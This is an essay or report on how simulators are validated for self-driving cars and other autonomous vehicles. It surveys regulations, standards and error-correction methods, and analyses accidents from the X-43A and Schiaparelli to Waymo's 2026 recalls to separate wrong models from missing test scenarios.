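UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria". The criteria are strict mainly about what manufacturers must document. Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required manufacturers to describe the simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum fidelity or accuracy, only the principle that a simulator's quality should be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators,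 so he has an interest in presenting simulation as essential.

The official record supports his account of the flexibility. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

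The authority can check the safety case with its own tests, but these may also be virtual, according to a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the authority runs virtual tests in the manufacturer's simulator, they could expose a bad controller but not an error in the simulator.

The authority's physical tests could expose simulator errors, depending on how apparent failures are handled. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer repeats any test that its car appears to fail. If the result differs, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This is reasonable if the first test was faulty, but results can also differ because real runs vary. In one of Fremont and colleagues' cases, the car passed in simulation but broke the distance rule in one of three track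 runs. A single repeat would probably have passed, even though the failure was real.

Regulators are also considering whether simulation could replace some of the physical tests in other vehicle regulations. A workshop summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. The UN's rules for driver assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, already have an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

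Regulators are also still discussing how learned controllers affect these rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 to examine whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements. Japan's concerns include the difficulty of reproducing such a system's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

### The United States and Britain

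American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates problems afterwards. No federal standard sets a tolerance for a driving simulator. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026) invited comments on the UN draft. Treaty members are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation, but a country that finds it can't may give notice and explain why.

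NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the update may cover simulators. The proposed topics include safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies", and the comment period runs until at least July 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no limit on simulator error and leaves the technical detail to later rules. Britain is also working with the European Commission on the proposal, based on Regulation No. 185, to let simulation replace physical tests.

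### Engineering standards

NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, resembles the EU assessment but also has engineers grade a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation and the quality of the input data. A high validation grade requires comparison with the real system, so it is more informative than a general claim of realism. But the grades have no units, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how far a simulated stopping distance might be from the real one.

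UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which the developer must support any use of simulation with argument and evidence. The standard sets no pass/fail limits for the product's performance. ISO 34502 is more useful for the coverage premise. It organises dangerous driving scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, other traffic or control of the vehicle, which helps testers notice missing cases.

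### Tolerances in aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical tolerances for the simulators that train pilots. Under Part 60 of the US aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares these simulators with data from the real aircraft. In a normal take-off, for example, the simulator must match the recorded airspeed to within 3 knots, the pitch angle to within 1.5 degrees and the height to within 20 feet.

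The regulator chose these limits, and they are much closer to a discrepancy bound than anything in the car rules. They are feasible partly because each simulator represents one type of aircraft and is tested on a fixed list of manoeuvres. Nobody could write a similar list for a car in city traffic. Even for aircraft, the tests bound the error only in the manoeuvres flown.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aircraft includes an objective for developers to provide "generalisation bounds". Such a bound is an upper limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, provided that both come from the same distribution. It doesn't cover the difference between simulated and real camera images, so developers who use simulated images also have to show that those images represent real operating conditions.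 The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours introducing the technology gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and doesn't specify how much a simulator may differ from reality.

For drone flights that need individual authorisation, European operators use a risk assessment method called SORA. It lets them demonstrate some emergency procedures in simulation instead of in flight if they show that the simulation is valid for that purpose. SORA gives no numerical test of validity, so someone has to judge it.

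### What developers publish

Waymo told a US Senate committee that it uses 12 methods to decide whether its driving system is ready for a particular vehicle, area and scale of operation. They include simulation, closed-course testing and driving on real roads, and Waymo judges the results against internal acceptance criteria. Using several methods is sensible, since a road test can reveal faults that the simulator misses. But the description doesn't specify how much simulator error Waymo would accept, or whether a poor result from one method could outweigh good results from the others. These gaps matter most for a new release, which has no road record yet.

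Volvo Cars has published more detail about one of its simulators. Fei and colleagues describe its comparison with track runs as part of meeting UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping. They say the rule requires manufacturers to establish a correlation between the simulator and physical tests.

Such a correlation can leave out parts of the real system and some of the test runs. Fei and colleagues' simulator used an imitation of the component that, in the real car, combines signals from several sensors into a list of objects. They also analysed only track runs that the team had executed and annotated successfully. They had good reasons for this, since a run in which the other vehicle misses its path provides little information about the simulator, but a regulator would want to know how many runs they excluded and why.

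Simulator suppliers also publish evidence. London reports that rFpro validated its simulated lighting, fog and overcast clouds against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theoretical and experimental data. Agreement with theory is closer to verification than to validation, because it can't reveal what the theory leaves out. rFpro also documents the range of conditions in which each result holds, which would help a manufacturer avoid relying on the simulator outside that range.

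### Carrying simulator error into the approval decision

A regulator could make better use of such comparisons by including the measured error in the approval decision. *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this and applies it to an approval rule for lane keeping. The method quantifies the simulator's errors and uncertainties, represents them in an error model, and uses that model to adjust the simulated safety results.

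For example, suppose a car must not cross the lane marking, and engineers record its smallest distance from the marking in each bend. They drive the real car through some gentle bends and simulate the same bends. The simulator overstates the distance by 0.05 m on average when the lateral acceleration is 1 m/s², and by 0.10 m when it is 2 m/s². A straight line through these errors predicts an overstatement of 0.15 m at 3 m/s². The engineers also allow 0.10 m either way for scatter in their measurements and uncertainty in the prediction.

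They can now assess two bends at 3 m/s² without driving them:

| | First bend | Second bend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated distance from the marking | 0.30 m | 0.20 m |
| Distance after subtracting the predicted error | 0.15 m | 0.05 m |
| Range after allowing for uncertainty | 0.05 to 0.25 m | −0.05 to 0.15 m |
| Decision | Pass | Not shown to be safe |

Without the correction, the car would have passed in both bends. The correction also makes the result easier to use than a correlation, because it is in metres and applies to a particular bend.

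Riedmaier and colleagues then tested the method against ground truth, the actual values it was meant to predict. They sorted its decisions into correct approvals, correct rejections, wrong approvals (missed hazards) and wrong rejections (false alarms). They found that the method had identified a systematic error in the simulator across several scenarios.

This is probably the closest practical counterpart to the formal safety argument. The predicted error range acts as a discrepancy bound that varies with the scenario, and engineers subtract it from the safety margin. As in reachset conformance, the result is a range of possible real outcomes.

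However, the range is an estimate, not a worst-case bound. If the tyres began to slide at 2.5 m/s², a line fitted to gentler bends could badly underestimate the error at 3 m/s². The observation premise still needs separate support. Engineers would also have to measure the errors again after retraining the controller.

### Bounds, statistics and judgement

Most of today's requirements and practices rest on statistical comparisons or expert judgement:

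| Requirement or practice | Who sets the tolerance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU: agreement between simulator and reality | Manufacturer | Statistical comparison |
| EU: safety margins for uncertainty | Manufacturer | Statistical comparison, with judgement about the model's structure |
| UN: explanation of discrepancies | Manufacturer | Expert judgement |
| NASA-STD-7009 grades | No numerical tolerance | Expert judgement |
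| UL 4600 safety case | Developer | Expert judgement |
| FAA: simulators for pilot training | Regulator | Bound, for the manoeuvres tested |
| EASA: generalisation bounds | Developer | Statistical bound on a network's performance, not on simulator error |
| SORA: simulated emergency procedures | No numerical tolerance | Expert judgement |
| Waymo's readiness decision | Waymo | Expert judgement, using several kinds of test |
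| Volvo's comparison with track runs | Volvo | Statistical comparison |
| Riedmaier and colleagues' method | Calculated from measured errors | Statistical comparison, used like a bound |

An expert's judgement can be better than a poorly chosen statistic. An experienced engineer might reject a simulator with a correlation of 0.99 because it has no model of wet roads. But another might accept it, and without a stated tolerance it is hard to show which of them is wrong.

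### Why the tolerance stays open

There are good reasons not to set one tolerance for every simulator. An error of 0.5 m hardly matters when a car follows another at 40 m, but it could hide a collision during parking. London adds that a simulator's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it, which makes products hard to compare. London suggests that this is why the UN draft had no accuracy threshold. An industry group is working on common measures of simulation quality.

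Regulators also doubt that they know enough to set performance limits for automated driving in general. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, quotes NHTSA as writing in 2025 that the necessary data, methods and metrics did not yet exist. A premature limit could reward developers for improving whatever is easiest to measure.

The Alliance supported the UN's global regulation but criticised its simulation rules. It called them "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and also complained that they don't define "sufficient" validation. These objections are compatible, since rules can require extensive paperwork without specifying what result is good enough. The Alliance warned that manufacturers could face testing with no defined end, and that authorities in different countries could judge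 the same simulator differently.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported safety cases but warned that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also argued that comparing a car with a competent and careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance, in its own comments on the draft, argued that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that official review before deployment would require. It preferred audits and document reviews that don't delay deployment.

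Regulators lack capacity, but they could check a simulator's error without reviewing an entire safety case. The manufacturer could propose a tolerance in metres for each use of the simulator, and the regulator could draw test cases at random once the manufacturer had finalized both the simulator and the controller. If the largest error in 99 paired runs stayed within the tolerance, the regulator would have a 99% conformal bound for a new run under the same conditions. At Fremont and colleagues' pace of about 25 track runs a day, this would take eight people four days. The bound wouldn't cover very rare failures, but the regulator could subtract the independently measured error from the simulated safety margin.

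## Accidents and losses in which a simulator hid the hazard

Crash investigators sometimes establish how wrong a simulator was and why nobody noticed in time. The clearest records concern four uncrewed aircraft and spacecraft lost between 2001 and 2023. Engineers had written the control rules for all four by hand instead of using learned controllers, so investigators could separate errors in the models from errors in the rules. Self-driving cars have learned components, but public records of their accidents contain little about simulators.

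### Two aircraft with less margin than predicted

NASA's X-43A was a 12-foot research aircraft for testing engines at more than five times the speed of sound. On 2 June 2001 a B-52 bomber dropped the first one over the Pacific, attached to a modified Pegasus rocket that was meant to accelerate it. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the vehicle began to pull up 8 s after release, and at 11.5 s it started rolling from side to side about 2.5 times a second, in growing swings. At 13 s the motor that moved the rudder stalled, and half a second later a control surface broke off. Safety staff on the ground then destroyed the vehicle.

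Engineers had predicted a gain margin of 8 dB for the roll control, meaning the loop's response could be 2.5 times as strong as modelled before the loop became unstable. The project required 6 dB, a factor of 2. When the board corrected the models, the predicted margin fell below 2 dB, a factor of less than 1.26.

The 6 dB requirement worked much like subtracting a discrepancy bound from a safety margin. It protected the vehicle as long as the models understated the loop's response by less than a factor of two, but the board's corrections were slightly larger than that.

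Several modest errors in the simulator helped hide the hazard. The models of the fins' motors and linkages were too stiff. Someone had entered wind-tunnel data incorrectly, and engineers had misread other wind-tunnel results because they had too little data. The models also left out how the heat protection changed the vehicle's shape. Even the corrected model predicted a stable flight. The board could reproduce the loss only by accounting for every error and also varying the uncertain parameters, which the engineers had not varied enough before the flight.

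The discrepancy premise therefore failed, and the narrow parameter ranges made this harder to notice. In the language of reachset conformance, the original models' reachable set left out the real flight, while the corrected models' set included it. (The board made the corrections knowing what had happened, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.)

Part of the trouble was that the rocket flew through denser air than Pegasus rockets normally do. The B-52 could carry only a limited weight, so the planners chose a lower path. Near the speed of sound, the pressure of the oncoming air was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. The engineers knew this, but some of their models came from Pegasus, and years of successful flights at higher altitude were little evidence that those models would work at the lower one.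 After more than two years of further work, a second X-43A flew successfully in March 2004.

Helios, a solar-powered flying wing that AeroVironment built for NASA, also crashed after a design change. An earlier version had reached 96,863 feet in 2001. For longer flights, the engineers added a fuel cell of about 520 pounds at the centre of the 247-foot wing and a 165-pound hydrogen tank near each tip. On 26 June 2003, half an hour into its second flight in this form, the aircraft broke up over the sea near Hawaii.

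The models had predicted the instability that destroyed the Helios prototype. Its wing bent upwards in flight, and Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004) report in *Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap* that, according to the models, the aircraft's nose would start to pitch up and down uncontrollably if the wingtips rose more than about 30 feet. The engineers therefore treated 30 feet as the edge of the safe region, and this limit was quite accurate. On the first flight the tips had usually been 11 to 17 feet up.

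The team didn't expect the wing to bend upward past 30 feet and stay there. Turbulence bent it, and then the controller and the flexible wing together kept it bent. As the tips rose, the controller raised the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the wing's trailing edge. The elevators on the outer 40 feet of each side were fixed, so only the middle of the wing lost lift. The tips also twisted in a direction that gave them more lift. The nose began to pitch, and the swings in airspeed roughly doubled with each cycle of 8 or 9 seconds, until the aircraft exceeded its design speed and the air tore off its skin.

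The discrepancy premise failed again because the real wing stayed bent when the engineers expected it to return to its usual shape. Noll and colleagues attribute the mismatch to linear analysis methods that treated the structure, aerodynamics and controls separately. Such methods can miss feedback between the parts even when they model each part correctly.

Their report is inconsistent about what the models had predicted. It concludes that the tools failed to predict the new version's greater sensitivity to disturbances, but it also lists a prediction of greater sensitivity among the warnings known before the flight. The models probably predicted some increase, but not that the wing would stay bent.

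A real test flight three weeks earlier had not exposed the problem. The aircraft flew flawlessly for about 15 hours, but the air was unusually calm, so the flight supported the models in smooth air and provided almost no evidence of their accuracy in turbulence.

### Two landers that misjudged their height

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency lander built to demonstrate a descent to Mars's surface. On 19 October 2016, its parachute opened as planned at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. The lander then swung much faster than the simulations had predicted, too fast for its rotation sensor to measure.

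According to the inquiry's timeline, reproduced by West East Space, while the sensor signalled that it was at its limit, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at that limiting rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth, and the software's estimate became wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

A radar altimeter measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software used the estimated orientation to convert that distance into a height. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of −3.9 km. The software calculated that the lander was below the surface and released the parachute. It fired the braking engines for 3 seconds instead of about 30, then switched them off at a height of about 3.7 km. The lander hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

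The first root cause identified by the Schiaparelli inquiry was a parachute model that was not conservative enough and predicted much gentler motion than occurred, so the discrepancy premise failed. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* adds that the statistical simulations included no worst cases, which is a failure of coverage.

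This error hid a second one. Since no simulated run reached the sensor's limit, nobody specified what the software should do there. When the hardware was delivered, nobody measured how long the sensor's warning lasted, and the software's developers believed it was 15 milliseconds. If the limit were 150 degrees per second, for example, holding that rate for 15 milliseconds would turn the estimate by only about 2 degrees, but a turn of 165 degrees would take 1.1 seconds. Spaceflight101 reports that the landing would probably have succeeded with a shorter warning.

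In effect, the real lander entered a mode, "sensor at its limit", that never occurred in the simulated runs, so no finite bound on the discrepancy between simulation and flight could hold. Small errors in the parachute's motion would have mattered little below that limit, but crossing it changed the rest of the descent.

The simulation of the control software seems to have been sound. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the agency could reproduce the failure by giving that simulation the erroneous sensor information. Engineers could have run this test before launch if they had thought the input possible. The BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry believed other checks in the software could still have saved the lander. One obvious check would have been to reject negative heights.

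The Japanese company ispace lost a lander on the Moon in April 2023. The lander completed its planned deceleration and was descending upright at under 1 m/s when it should have touched down, but it was still about 5 km above the ground. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the surface, and it ran out of fuel first.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the cause was a cliff at the rim of a crater. When the lander passed over it, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured height rose sharply. To guard against a broken sensor, the software filtered out any measurement too far from its own estimate. It therefore rejected the correct measurements and relied on the estimate from then on.

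ispace had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, according to SpaceNews, and it moved the site after completing its main design review in February 2021. The company ran numerous landing simulations but acknowledges that they didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route. Its chief technology officer was blunter, as The Hill's *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch* reports, and said that they did not incorporate the new site's terrain.

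This is the clearest coverage failure of the four. The testers had to supply the terrain and didn't include enough of it. If they had included the crater rim, the simulated lander would probably have made the same mistake, because nothing in ispace's account suggests that the simulated engines, gravity or altimeter were wrong.

Both landers had a working altimeter, but in each case the software gave more weight to a faulty estimate. ispace's filter treated a large disagreement between the two as a sensor error, whereas the runtime monitors described earlier treat it as a model error. Either interpretation can be right, and choosing one means assuming which errors are likely. Testers therefore need simulated runs in which the estimate is wrong as well as runs in which the sensor is wrong.

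### What these cases show about learned controllers

These losses can't show how often neural networks fail, or whether one would have done better in these cases. A network trained on varied terrain might have handled the crater rim. But the models were wrong about the fins, the wing, the parachute and the ground, so they would have misled engineers about any controller tested with them.

Training a controller in the simulator could have made one of these errors worse. The X-43A's rolling grew mainly because its control system reacted too strongly. In a simulator that overstates how strong a reaction the vehicle can tolerate, a strong reaction performs well because it corrects deviations quickly. Reinforcement learning would tend to favor a controller that reacts this way, just as it exploits other simulator errors.

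The Helios controller's hand-written rules also helped the investigators. To check whether the controller had malfunctioned, they entered the recorded sensor readings into a spreadsheet and recalculated its elevator commands for the last minute and a half. The results matched the commands sent, so the investigators could rule out a software fault and examine why the rules produced those commands. Rerunning a neural network on its recorded inputs would also confirm that it had run correctly, but it would explain much less about why the network produced a particular command.

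Three of the four losses followed a change that took the machine away from the conditions its engineers knew best. The X-43A's rocket flew a lower path, Helios carried concentrated weights, and ispace's lander had a new destination. Developers of learned controllers often make this kind of change when they retrain. The car brake described earlier left its model's reachable sets after engineers changed a single controller setting, and retraining a network can change its behaviour in far more ways.

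### The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Some of the car's software was learned, including the part that recognised objects. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, Automotive Fleet reports, but the software didn't properly identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking and prevented its own software from braking hard immediately. It relied instead on the person behind the wheel, who was watching a video.

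The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause of the Uber crash. Its letter to the regulator lists two safety issues: Uber's inadequate safety culture and the lack of risk management requirements for testing on public roads. The NTSB didn't blame a simulator, so counting this crash as a failure of simulation would be a mistake.

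The crash does show why a test programme of this kind is hard to simulate. Avoiding Herzberg depended on the car, the software and the operator. A simulator that assumed an attentive operator would have been wrong about the part that mattered most, however accurately it modelled the Volvo. The safety board called the underlying problem automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

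Simulation appears in the record mainly as a way to estimate what might otherwise have happened. Volvo ran 20 simulated tests with its own emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided the crash in 17, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). This suggests that switching the system off mattered, but it doesn't show that the system had an 85% chance of saving the pedestrian, because the 20 tests may not represent her possible movements in the right proportions.

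Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reports. At 18 m/s, about the car's real speed, the car would have been 72 m from her with 4 seconds left, and braking at a moderate 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 54 m. By this rough calculation, the simulated stopping distance could be too short by up to 18 m and the car would still have stopped before hitting her.

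The weaker part of Uber's claim is that the new software would have recognized the pedestrian. If engineers ran the software on the original sensor recordings, it was processing real images, and the result is good evidence about that night. But the engineers already knew about this crash when they revised the software, so the result is much weaker evidence that it would recognize a pedestrian in a different situation.

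An accident on 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars because of the software that responds after a collision. In the recall, Cruise didn't attribute the error to a simulator, so we can't tell whether its tests lacked the scenario or a model was wrong. The case suggests checking whether other companies' tests continue after a collision. Testers often score a run by the smallest distance to a pedestrian. If the run ended at the first contact, the observation premise would fail, because the outputs would leave out what the car did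 next, such as dragging the pedestrian.

Road testing would have been a slow way to find this fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars would have had to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Simulating an impact followed by an attempt to pull over would have been much quicker, but only if someone had thought to test that scenario.

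### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have a much better record, but the company has had to recall them over ordinary hazards that it had missed. The first recall, in February 2024, came after two cars hit the same pickup truck on the same day. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and Waymo's software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. In June 2024 Waymo recalled its cars again after one hit a telephone pole. Later recalls concerned gates and chains, stopped school buses and flooded roads.

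Testers could plausibly have missed the scenario of a truck being towed at an angle, since few would think of it. A missing scenario is a less likely explanation for the telephone pole, because poles are common in cities. The software had given the pole a low damage rating. Neither recall shows that a simulator was inaccurate, since a company could have an accurate simulator and still omit the right test or judge danger by the wrong rule.

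The closed freeway lanes are the most informative case because Waymo recalled its cars over them twice. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that cars had driven onto closed ramps and into closed lanes before the June 2026 recall. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding something else, which is a fault in how the car makes decisions.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. A day after three cars entered an active construction zone, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips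 nationwide. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. A second recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

After June, nobody at Waymo could have been unaware of closed lanes as a type of scenario. That leaves at least three explanations for the autumn incidents:

- The tests included closed lanes but not the particular combinations of traffic, signs and speed that caused trouble.
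- The simulated cars avoided closures that real cars entered, because the simulator got the sensor data or the other drivers wrong.
- The tests revealed remaining failures, and Waymo judged them rare enough to continue.

The first would be a failure of coverage and the second a failure of the discrepancy premise. In the third, the simulator would have worked as intended. The published accounts of the recall don't establish which explanation is right, and it would be unfair to assume the second just because the cars failed on the road.

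Waymo's interim remedy was to stop all freeway driving. The safety argument then no longer has to cover freeways, so this is a sound response to uncertainty about the software, though it leaves the software uncorrected. Li and colleagues' method for perception contracts similarly excludes lighting conditions in which perception is poor.

A large fleet can evidently have a very good average record and still repeat a recognisable error.

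### Telling a missing scenario from a wrong model

The difference between a missing scenario and a wrong model matters because testers can add a scenario, sometimes within a day, but correcting a model requires new measurements of the real machine.

Investigators can often distinguish a missing test scenario from a wrong simulator by recreating the conditions of the accident in the original simulator, as Fremont and colleagues did with four of their track runs. If the simulated machine fails too, the scenario was missing from the tests, and if it succeeds, the simulator was wrong about something. For the X-43A, this test would have pointed to a wrong model, since even the corrected simulation stayed stable until the board varied its parameters.

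Some accidents involve both. Schiaparelli's control simulation reproduced the failure once it received the right inputs, but the parachute model could not have produced them.

| Case | What engineers expected | What happened | Premise that failed | Learned controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-43A, 2001 | Roll margin of 8 dB | Growing roll, loss of control | Discrepancy, with too little variation of parameters | No |
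| Helios, 2003 | Wing would stay below 30 feet of bend | Wing stayed bent and pitching grew | Discrepancy | No |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Gentle swinging under the parachute | Sensor reached its limit, false height | Discrepancy, then coverage | No |
| ispace, 2023 | Normal landing | Correct height readings rejected at a crater rim | Coverage | No |
| Uber, 2018 | Operator would intervene | Operator was not watching | Simulator not blamed | Partly |
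| Cruise, 2023 | Car would respond safely after a collision | Car dragged a pedestrian | Simulator not blamed | Partly |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | Not published | Cars entered closed lanes, before and after a recall | Unknown | Partly |

The observation premise isn't the main failure in any row. The nearest example is the acceptance test for Schiaparelli's sensor, which didn't record how long the warning lasted. The lack of such failures in the table shouldn't be taken as evidence that the premise usually holds, because an inquiry is also less likely to have data on a quantity that testers never measured.

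Three of the four aerospace losses involved a wrong model and one a missing scenario, but four cases are far too few to generalise from. A more useful pattern is that the errors involved more than one part of the system. The X-43A's loss required errors in both the fins and the aerodynamics. The Helios wing stayed bent because of its interaction with the controller, and Schiaparelli's parachute caused a fault in the lander's height calculation. Engineers who validate each part separately, as the EU rules allow, could miss all three problems.

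### What the public record leaves out

The aerospace inquiries may have found model errors partly because they had to look for them. The X-43A sank in about 1,200 feet of water and nobody tried to recover it, so the board worked from radioed data, new wind-tunnel tests and the models. The board examined 613 possible faults and identified 11 as direct contributors. Investigators of road crashes usually have the car, its recordings and often a person whose conduct they can examine, so they can explain a crash without checking what the developer's simulator predicted.

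Even the X-43A record is incomplete. NASA (2003) withheld two of the report's eleven chapters, including the one with the detailed findings, citing export controls, commercial confidentiality and internal deliberations. The public chapters list the models that were wrong and give the total loss of margin, but not how much each error contributed. An engineer would need those numbers to work out how accurate a fin model has to be.

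Car companies publish less. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the National Transportation Safety Board criticises the safety reports that developers of automated cars submit to the American regulator. The reports are voluntary, the regulator doesn't evaluate them, and many lack meaningful technical information. Recall notices have to describe a defect and its remedy, but the accounts of Waymo's recalls don't reveal whether its simulated cars had passed the tests that its real cars failed.

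The largest gap in the record is the hazards that simulators caught. If a developer finds in simulation that a new release drives into closed lanes, it can correct the release before anyone is at risk, and there is no inquiry or recall. Such cases may be common, and they are probably the main reason developers value simulators. Dividing the known failures by the number of simulated miles therefore can't show how often simulators miss hazards. Estimating that would require developers to publish both the hazards they found in simulation and those they first met on the road, and to report what the simulator predicted for each road hazard when they ran it again.
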